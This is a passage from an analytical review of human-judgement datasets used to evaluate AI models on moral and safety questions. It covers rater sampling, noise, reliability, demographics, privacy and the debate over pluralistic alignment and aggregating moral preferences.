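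The studies agree most on that second question. Post-trained models that answer for themselves or play individual people tend to give less varied answers than people do, whether the task is a Reddit quarrel, a poll question or a psychology experiment. This is still true of models from late 2026. Much of the error also seems correctable with information about the people concerned, such as their answers to similar questions or the values they usually mention.

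It is less clear how well models can describe moral disagreement when asked directly. Claude's good result on OpinionQA comes mostly from questions that aren't normative, its DICES result could come largely from predicting "no", and its Moral Machine result is worse than guessing. A better test would be to ask current models how the raters split on Scruples, MoralMoments or PluriHarms.

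## How the raters were chosen and how much disagreement is noise

How closely a model can match people's answers depends partly on how researchers recruited the raters, how many judged each item, and whether they would give the same answer again. The table compares the main datasets on these points. It gives averages where raters judged different numbers of items.

| Dataset | Raters and how researchers found them | Raters per item | Items per rater | Answer format | Published about each rater |
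|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 2.3 million website visitors, self-selected | under 2 | about 17 | one of two outcomes | code; about a fifth also answered a demographic survey |
| Scruples (Anecdotes) | Reddit users who chose to comment | median 8 | unknown | one of five verdicts | nothing, only vote counts |
| OpinionQA | Pew's panel, invited through random addresses | about 2,500–10,200 | 67–139 per poll | multiple choice | individual answers and 12 traits |
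| GlobalOpinionQA | national survey samples | 1,200 or more per country in the World Values Survey | unknown | multiple choice | nothing, only country shares |
| DICES-350 | 123 people in the US, with quotas for age and ethnicity | 123 (104 after removals) | 350 | yes, no or unsure | code and demographics |
| DICES-990 | 173 people in India and the US | 60–70 | about 370 | yes, no or unsure | code and demographics |
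| PluriHarms | 100 people in the US, through Prolific | 100 | 150 | score from 0 to 100 | code, demographics and psychology |
| LeWiDi 2023 | four existing datasets with 3 to over 800 raters | 2–8 | under 70 to over 1,000 | yes or no | code; background for some |
| LeWiDi 2025 | four existing datasets with 4 to 872 raters | up to 21 | about 40 to 500 | scale or category | code and demographics, with gaps |
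| Collective Alignment 1 | about 1,000 people in 19 countries | about 17 | 5–20 | ranking of four answers | rankings, reasons and demographics |

Only the two poll-based datasets use samples meant to represent whole populations. DICES-350 instead uses quotas to get enough people in each group for comparisons. Of its 104 remaining raters, 47% belong to Generation Z and 24% are White, so its soft labels describe that panel, not the American public. A researcher could weight the groups as Pew does, but 27 people would then have to represent all Americans older than millennials.

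Adding more raters does not correct for selection bias. The Moral Machine's 2.3 million visitors allow very precise estimates of their own preferences, but these may differ from the preferences of the wider population.

### The arithmetic of small samples

Suppose people are split 50/50 on whether an act is wrong, and five of them judge it. There are 32 equally likely patterns of answers. In 2 of them all five raters agree, so the observed share is off by 0.5. In 10 patterns the raters split 4 to 1 and the share is off by 0.3, and in 20 they split 3 to 2 and it is off by 0.1. The average error is

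(2 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.1) / 32 = 0.19

For larger samples, the average error is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of raters. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many raters.

| Raters per item | Average error, 50/50 split | Average error, 80/20 split | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | ArMIS, the Arabic tweets in LeWiDi 2023 |
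| 5 | 0.19 | 0.13 | MD-Agreement, also in LeWiDi 2023 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.12 | median anecdote in Scruples |
| 17 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Collective Alignment 1 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 0.06 | average dilemma in the Moral Dilemma Dataset |
| 104 | 0.04 | 0.03 | DICES-350 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.02 | MoralMoments |

When there are two possible answers, these errors are also the total variation distances for a model that predicts the true shares exactly. Testing it on thousands of items would not lower the average distance, because errors in both directions count as positive and never cancel out. Researchers can estimate this minimum distance with the best achievable score from Scruples or by resampling the raters.

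Majority labels are also unreliable in small samples. If 60% of people condemn an act, the majority in a sample will find it acceptable 32% of the time with five raters, 20% with 17 and 2% with 101.

In the Moral Dilemma Dataset, sampling noise explains little of the gap of about 0.34 between OpenAI's models and people on the most divided dilemmas. The noise floor is higher than 0.07 here because Russo and colleagues also sampled each model's verdicts, once per human vote. Two samples of 32 from the same evenly split population differ by about 0.10 on average. The researchers' value profiles reduced the gap on those dilemmas to 0.05, which is less than sampling noise alone would normally produce. This can happen because they sorted the dilemmas by the observed votes, which selects cases where the sample happened to fall near an even split. A 50/50 guess would have done about as well, so the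 result does not show that the method found the true splits.

In DICES-350, noise is small for the whole panel but not for its subgroups. The panel has nine White men, and an evenly split group of that size has an average error of 0.14. The problem is smaller in the polls, where a group that makes up 2% of a poll of 2,500 has about 50 raters and an average error of about 0.06.

New datasets still use very small panels. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,448 prompts from six Asia-Pacific countries, each pairing a text with an image. For a sample of the prompts, three local raters judged whether a model's response was safe and culturally appropriate. The dataset keeps each rater's label, but three people drawn at random from an evenly divided population will all agree a quarter of the time, so many items with unanimous labels may still divide the wider population.

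### More items or more raters

A researcher who can afford 5,000 ratings could have five people judge each of 1,000 items, or 100 people judge each of 50. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares this choice to reviewing a restaurant by having 1,000 people try one meal each or having 20 people each try the same 50 meals.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) uses simulation to study this question. The researchers fitted a statistical distribution to a real dataset and drew artificial human ratings from it. They drew one model's ratings from the same distribution, so that model was as good as a model can be. They drew a second model's ratings from a slightly altered distribution and checked whether a significance test could detect which model was better. For many common measures, five to ten ratings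 per item were too few. With 1,000 items, comparing the models' average errors required at least 25 raters per item. Counting the items on which each model came closer to the human ratings worked better with more items and fewer raters per item.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the method to categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". The table shows the smallest budget that separated the two models in simulations based on DICES where the worse model's distribution was 30% noise.

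| Measure | Total ratings | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 1,000 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | 500 | 80 |
| Number of items on which each model is closer | 1,000 | 20 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 1,000 | 300 |

Korn and Welty conclude that anyone interested in the range of opinion often needs more than ten raters per item. This is reasonable advice for datasets of moral judgements, but the exact numbers should be treated with caution. With 80 raters per item, a budget of 500 ratings covers only six conversations. That might be enough to distinguish two simulated models, but it could not represent the situations in which people use a chatbot. The recommendation also depends on the statistical tool: with the same 500 ratings, Pandita and colleagues got the narrowest confidence interval for total variation distance using seven raters per item.

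These simulations also treated every rating as coming from a new person. In practice, a strict rater in DICES-350 raises the "unsafe" share on all 350 conversations. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) therefore resamples DICES raters together with all their answers. Detecting a model with 20% of its answers altered then took 2,500 ratings when the metric was the average error in the label distribution. Treating each rater's answers as independent made 1,000 seem enough. In a dataset of toxic comments, where the same people rated batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 when the metric was accuracy and 30% of the answers were altered. Researchers can only make this correction if the dataset identifies which ratings came from the same person.

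*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, finding that rating each document once produced more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. But the study compared only one rating with two, and it aimed to rank systems, not to measure how people's judgements divide. MoralMoments, which has about 400 judgements on each of its 135 dilemmas, is probably a better test of that division than Scruples, with its 32,766 anecdotes. Scruples is more useful for training because it covers far more kinds of quarrel.

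### Asking raters twice

Sampling noise would exist even if every rater were certain of their answer. Raters can also click carelessly or change their minds, and asking them the same question again gives some idea of how often they do.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two AI answers were. They saw some pairs again much later, with the answers in reverse order, and every repeat score was within one point of the original. Agreement between raters was much weaker, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. This suggests that each rater had a stable standard but that standards differed between raters, although one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale.

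*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found much less stability. Two raters scored the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time, and their new scores correlated with their own earlier ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. The two raters' second-round scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.68. Carelessness alone would not produce this pattern, and the raters may have developed a more similar understanding of the scale.

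Raters can change their labels between rounds because they have learned, as well as through error. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) has raters label the same texts before and after the main round of work, a design suited to studying this learning. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends repeating whole annotation tasks, both at different times and with new groups of raters. A high correlation between the rounds' average scores would show that the overall result is stable, even if individual raters' labels are not.

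None of these tasks is normative. The closest evidence on moral verdicts comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked people to judge Reddit stories twice. Among those who saw no votes between rounds, 5.3% changed their verdict or became less confident. Even if they had all changed their verdict, and each change came from a random slip in one of the two rounds, the slip rate would be only about 2.7% per judgement. Slips at that rate would make a unanimous community look split 97 to 3, not 60 to 40. The true rate could be higher, because people may have remembered their first answers, and someone who misreads a story the same way twice looks consistent. Slips also cause more errors in DICES because of its one-"yes" rule.

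### Misread instructions and different readings

Raters who answer carefully and consistently can still disagree because they have understood the task differently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for such cases in DICES-350. They listed what each conversation contained, such as a false claim or a chatbot that changes the subject. For each rater, they then trained a small model to find combinations of these features that predicted an "unsafe" label. Comparing these rules with rules learned from the expert labels revealed three patterns:

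- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's last reply.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected to friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues class the first pattern as a misunderstanding of the task and the other two as signs of an unclear policy. Better instructions would fix the misunderstanding, but clarifying the policy requires deciding what counts as safe, and the researchers acknowledge that such decisions often depend on values. The labels alone are not always enough to tell these explanations apart. A rater who flags a mild reply to a racist remark may have judged the wrong speaker, or may believe that a chatbot should never let such a remark pass. The analysis covers 43,050 ratings, the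 total from all 123 raters, so it appears to include the 19 whom the dataset's creators had flagged as unreliable. These raters may have misunderstood the task more often than the others.

Raters can also explain their own disagreements. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three people per language labelled what Reddit comments implied about their targets. For 47 English comments, the raters then looked at one another's answers, corrected their own mistakes and classified the remaining disagreements. The table shows the results for one question, which asked what kind of claim the comment implied, such as one about a group's behaviour or its nature.

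| Outcome | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Raters had agreed from the start | 38% |
| Someone had made a mistake | 11% |
| Different answers were all correct | 23% |
| Raters read the comment differently, but each reading was valid | 15% |
| Raters could not reconcile their answers, at least in part | 13% |

On this question, only about a sixth of the disagreements were plain mistakes. Some comments had several correct answers. A typical one, about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, both described harm to Muslim Turks and criticised President Erdoğan. The raters had to choose one main point, and one chose the harm while another chose the criticism.

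Mistakes affected 2% to 21% of comments, depending on which of the eight questions was asked. These figures may be too low, since people who review their own work have a reason to call an error an interpretation. More importantly, the raters had already agreed that all 47 comments had a toxic implication. The exercise is therefore good evidence about different readings of a text, but it leaves out disagreement over whether a comment was toxic at all, where differences in values would matter most.

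### Psychiatrists who disagreed on principle

If disagreement came mainly from inattention or lack of expertise, trained specialists should agree more. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this with three psychiatrists, who first spent 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing their differences. They then rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and correctness.

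The psychiatrists' reliability was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, where mistakes are most dangerous, than about replies to people with ADHD.

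Reliability was lowest for ratings of how well a reply explained the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist explained that they gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

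This disagreement clearly wasn't caused by carelessness. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three raters had coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their scores reflects nobody's judgement. The first conclusion seems right for this quality, but the scoring guide also contributed to the disagreement. If it had asked whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, the two psychiatrists would probably have agreed. They would still have disagreed about whether a reply needs that statement. A precise question can therefore hide a difference in values as well as remove confusion.

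The evidence that each psychiatrist applied a consistent philosophy across all their scores is weaker. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the strictest rater also saw the most potential harm, because that rater gave the highest harm scores. But they describe 5 as the best score on every scale, so high scores would mean the rater saw the least harm. The interviews also took place after the rating, and Oesterling and colleagues point out that people's explanations of their decisions are often rationalisations.

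### What demographics explain

Raters' backgrounds added little to predictions of their labels in PluriHarms and the 2025 shared task, although one might expect them to matter if values cause much of the disagreement. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reviews earlier work with similar results. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found that a rater's own labelling behaviour predicted safety labels better than demographics did, and Davani and colleagues (2024) found the same for moral values.

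Saakyan and colleagues nevertheless argue that culture matters. They searched more than a thousand records for safety datasets that report both raters' demographics and their countries, and found only eight. They used a map of national values from the World Values Survey to place each rater in a cultural zone, such as Latin America or the Confucian countries. They then tested whether adding the cultural zone improved the fit of statistical models that already accounted for differences in how strict raters were and how harmful items were.

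Culture helped explain differences between raters in six of the eight datasets, even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The effect was small, with culture reducing the unexplained differences by 4.6% on average. The largest reduction, 18.5%, came from a dataset in which people from each culture rated different images, so some of it could be due to the images. Without that dataset, the average is 2.7%.

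The two sets of findings are compatible because culture and demographics shift a group's average rating enough to detect in a large sample, even though they are weak predictors of any one member's ratings. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot's replies offend people in a particular country therefore has to recruit raters there.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how often a panel without one cultural group would miss a problem. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. About 10% of items were probably unsafe according to exactly one quadrant, or about 3% with a stricter probability threshold.

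Some of the 10% is probably sampling noise, because the method accepts quadrants with as few as three raters. If two quadrants had identical views, and 30% of people in each called an item unsafe, the method would flag that item by chance 17% of the time with three raters from each, or about 2% of the time at the stricter threshold of 0.7. Most of the datasets have more raters per item than that. In DICES-990, 107 conversations were unsafe only to the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant and 23 only to the secular, self-expressive one. Chance cannot easily explain this gap, since the two numbers should be about equal if the groups had the same views. All the raters lived in India or the United States, so this is a difference between two countries, and it could partly reflect how raters in each country understood the task.

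### The privacy cost of rater-level data

Details about raters that help researchers explain disagreement can also help someone identify those raters. Saakyan and colleagues warn that this risk grows as datasets include more information about the people in them.

Removing names offers limited protection in small panels. In DICES-350, two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations for 104 raters, an average of three or four people in each. Adding two levels of education reduces the average to fewer than two. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part could sometimes find their row and read their 350 judgements about race, sex and politics. A PluriHarms rater's row would also reveal their questionnaire answers about empathy and moral concerns. The four raters in the LeWiDi paraphrase data are even easier to identify.

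Publishing only totals, as Scruples and GlobalOpinionQA do, avoids most of the risk of identifying raters, but it prevents researchers from predicting individual raters' answers or correcting for raters who appear more than once. A compromise is to publish a code for each rater with only broad demographic categories. This would reduce accuracy in predicting individuals only slightly, because demographics add little to what a rater's past answers already show. It would make smaller groups harder to compare, and a long list of answers can still identify someone who has expressed the same unusual opinions elsewhere.

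## Whether a model should match the distribution of human judgements

Scores on these datasets measure only how well a model predicts a community's judgements. A model could predict almost exactly how raters divide on every item and still fail to represent the public fairly or to judge well.

### What a good match shows

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an invented example in which a model exactly matches the overall distribution of answers but misrepresents both groups in the population. The groups are equal in size, and answer A is chosen by 80% of one and 20% of the other, so it gets half of all the answers. A model that swaps the two groups' distributions still predicts an even split overall. Its total variation distance is 0 for the whole population and 0.6 for each group. Only data broken down by group could reveal such an error.

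A model can also be a small distance from the human distribution while leaving out a minority's answer. If raters split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1. Fair representation also depends on whose answers the dataset contains. A model with a perfect score on Scruples would represent the people who comment on one Reddit forum.

Even a fair representation of the right people's judgements may be a bad guide to how a model should act. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. A model that predicted those views perfectly would treat Roma people unjustly if it acted on them.

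### Three goals for a model that faces disagreement

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things a model could do when people disagree. The question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets, which Wu and Bodhwani use, can illustrate all three.

- Answer in proportion to the population, which Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism. The prompt might be "Should the city expand its car-free streets? Choose one: broadly, with exemptions, or not at all." If residents split 50%, 30% and 20%, the model should give the three answers that often.
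- Present the range of reasonable answers, or Overton pluralism, after the political term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable. The prompt might be "What should I think of the plan for car-free streets?" A single reply should then cover all three positions.
- Adopt a named perspective on request, or steerable pluralism. The prompt might be "Assess the plan as someone whose priority is access for people with limited mobility." The reply should follow from that priority.

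Each goal needs different human data, so a dataset that can test one may be useless for another.

| Goal | Data needed | Datasets that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in proportion | how a defined population divides | OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA for national publics; Scruples, MoralMoments, DICES and PluriHarms for their own raters |
| Present the range | which views people consider reasonable | none directly |
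| Adopt a perspective | answers from people who hold it | OpinionQA for American groups, GlobalOpinionQA and the Moral Machine for countries, DICES for its larger demographic groups |

The table leaves out tests of rater-level prediction, which Wu and Bodhwani treat as a separate problem.

Vote counts are a poor test of whether a model presents the range of reasonable answers, because a view with 10% support could be a thoughtful minority position or a prejudice. Sorensen and colleagues suggest collecting people's answers, grouping similar ones and then polling people on which are reasonable. The explanations behind the Reddit verdicts and the full set of criteria in CoVal could supply the answers, but nobody has polled people on which of those answers are reasonable.

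With such a list, Wu and Bodhwani would give a reply two scores: coverage, the share of the listed views that it includes, and validity, the share of the views it presents that are on the list. If the list has four views and a reply presents five, three of which are on the list, its coverage is 75% and its validity 60%. Coverage alone would reward a model for mentioning every view it could generate. Few researchers have tested the goal of presenting the range of views. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by goal and by the kind of population studied, counting a paper once for each combination it tested. They counted answering in proportion 18 times, adopting a perspective 16 times and presenting the range only 4 times.

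In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training method designed to make a model give answers in the same proportions as people do. Several now exist. Suh and colleagues train models on polls, and *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a method that uses data on how people's values are distributed for each question. The question of whether developers should pursue this goal is more pressing now that they can move models towards it.

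### The case for matching and the case against

One argument for matching the distribution is that nobody is a neutral judge of contested questions. Santurkar and colleagues note that any reply to such a question, even a refusal, conveys an opinion. Ordinary training on human feedback fits a model to an average preference, and Sorensen and colleagues criticise this approach for treating real differences between people as noise. A public distribution is at least a standard that outsiders can check and that the developer did not invent.

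Matching could also protect minority views and make a model's answers more honest about controversy. A model that always gives the majority's answer never gives the minority's, even if 45% of people hold it. But these two arguments support telling users about a disagreement more than answering in proportion. If people split 55 to 45 and a model answered in proportion, 55% of users who asked once would see only the majority view, 45% would see only the minority view, and none would learn that the question is contested. A reply that presented both views, with the support for each, would serve both aims better.

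The case for proportional answers is stronger when the user wants to know what people think. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) argues that the distribution of public opinion is often the useful target in policy design, public communication and health guidance. For example, an official planning a vaccination campaign needs to know how many people will object. The model has to predict that number accurately, but its own advice doesn't have to vary in the same proportions.

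Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model matching the distribution of human judgements would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. They suggest allowing only reasonable answers, but someone would then have to decide which answers are reasonable, which brings back the problem of finding a neutral judge.

They also ask which population a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match. Most of the datasets here don't represent a wider public. Better sampling would help but would not settle whether the assistant should match the user's city, the user's country or the world.

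The most practical objection to matching the distribution is that an assistant often has to act. If 40% of raters consider a request harmful, the assistant must either help or refuse. Refusing at random in 40% of conversations would offer little protection, because a user who asked three times would have a 94% chance of getting help. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable where developers need tight control over a model's behaviour.

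The other two goals also have drawbacks. A model that presents a range of views can give a fringe position the same standing as a well-supported one. A model that adopts perspectives on request can reduce a group to a stereotype, as Anthropic's 2023 model did when it answered as a Russian. Santurkar and colleagues warn that such a model could also create echo chambers.

### Learning ethics from people's verdicts

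Much of the criticism of learning from crowds concerns Delphi, a model that gives short moral verdicts, such as "it's wrong", on situations that users describe. Its training data included the paired actions from Scruples. *Can machines learn morality?* (2021), which introduced Delphi, describes the model as predicting people's ethical judgements but also as a first step towards a moral reasoning system.

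Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a revised version of their earlier critique, that these descriptions conflict. A collection of verdicts can describe what people think, but a system's verdict to a user that an act is wrong is a claim about what people ought to do, whatever its developers call it. At most, one could expect the system's verdicts to resemble those the people polled gave at the time.

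Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgements. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality in the same way, because a moral verdict can't be checked by measurement. Philosophers who believe in moral truths would dispute part of this, but even if they are right, averaging is unreliable because it can't cancel a prejudice that most people share. It does cancel errors that differ from person to person, a benefit that Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) mention in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* when they discuss combining people's moral views.

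Talat and colleagues also argue that ethics develops through dissent. Americans once widely accepted slavery, and that changed because people argued against it. A model trained on the average view gives its users nobody to argue with or hold responsible, since the raters have no control over how the model uses their answers. This is a serious objection to using such a model as a judge, but a weaker one to publishing disaggregated labels, which at least preserve the dissenting answers.

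Other critics object to using such data as a test. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that a benchmark rewarding agreement with the Moral Machine's totals uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) doubts that any method of aggregating preferences can avoid the naturalistic fallacy, here the mistake of deriving what people should do from what they prefer. A developer could add a moral premise, such as that the right act is the one that best satisfies people's preferences, but would have to defend that premise with something other than the survey.

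Dataset creators mostly agree that their data can't settle what is right. Lourie and colleagues say that people must decide which norms to build into a system, and that the system must be able to anticipate the norms of the communities where it operates. They designed Scruples for the second task. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe and say that developers should not optimise for it indiscriminately. Matching a group's views more closely may be undesirable if, for example, those views are racist. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the raters' criteria in CoVal may conflict with principles such as intellectual freedom or safety.

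These replies successfully defend the datasets, but they do not constrain how others later use the data, as Delphi's use of Scruples shows. Even a purely descriptive answer, such as "60% of people would blame you", could influence a user's verdict, as the vote counts did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

### From a distribution to a decision

Noothigattu and colleagues deliberately took the step from description to decision. They argued that a driverless car could make ethical choices without agreed principles by aggregating people's opinions, and built a system to do so from Moral Machine data. It has four steps:

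1. Collect each rater's choices between pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million raters.
2. Estimate how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of girls or whether pedestrians are crossing illegally. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights.
3. Average the weights over all raters.
4. In an emergency, score the available outcomes with the average weights and choose the highest.

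The car would use the system only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle the matter.

The averaged model made the same choice as a vote among the raters' individual models in 98.2% of tests with two possible outcomes and 95.1% of tests with ten. This shows that averaging the models in the third step loses little, but not that the individual models are accurate, since each was based on only about 14 answers. In a simulation with fewer features, models based on 30 answers per rater picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models based on 100 answers did so 92.4% of the time. With two outcomes, the side with fewer votes almost always lost under the averaged model.

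Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may have been poorly informed and that considering gender or profession is contentious. Most people wanted cars to ignore gender when Bigman and Gray gave them that option, but Noothigattu and colleagues' system would give it a weight. The method may suit decisions with informed participants better. Some of the same researchers used it with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared possible recipients, with many participants making up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted about 90% of their choices.

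Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging raters' weights affects a minority. They assumed two groups, with the same weights for everyone within a group. Suppose 70% of raters care only about saving more lives and 30% care only about sparing people who obey the law. With the weight for lives listed first, the majority's weights are (1, 0), the minority's are (0, 1), and the average is (0.7, 0.3).

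In one dilemma, the first outcome is better by 1 point on lives and the second by 2 points on lawfulness. The first scores 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and the second 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the majority's preferred outcome wins. The minority's wins only when the difference in lawfulness is more than 2.33 times the difference in lives. If every direction of difference is equally common, as the researchers assume, this happens in 26% of the dilemmas on which the groups disagree, less than the minority's 30% share of the population.

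The shortfall grows as the groups' values diverge. If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow of length 1, with an angle φ between the arrows, the average points at an angle β from the majority's arrow, where

tan β = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

and α is the minority's share of the population. The minority wins a fraction β/φ of the disputes.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they agree | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
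|---|---|---|
| 60° | 67% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 33% | 21% |
| 150° | 17% | 13% |

The majority can do even better by misreporting its values. In the example, it could claim weights of about (0.90, −0.43), as if to punish people for obeying the law. The average weight on lawfulness would then be zero, and the majority would win every dispute. Feffer and colleagues proved that this always happens when there is a stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its report. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, but people might if they knew carmakers would use the results.

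Averaging still gives the minority more influence than some alternatives do. In this example, the minority would win none of the disputes under a separate majority vote on each dilemma, or if the median of each weight were used. A "random dictatorship", which picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences, would on average give the minority 30% of the disputes and give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. Among decision rules, it is the closest equivalent to a model that answers in proportion to the population. Economists have called it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance, an objection that seems especially strong when the decision is whom a car should kill. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better voting rule could reconcile conflicting values by itself, and recommend that the people affected also debate the question, which the Moral Machine gave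 its raters no opportunity to do.
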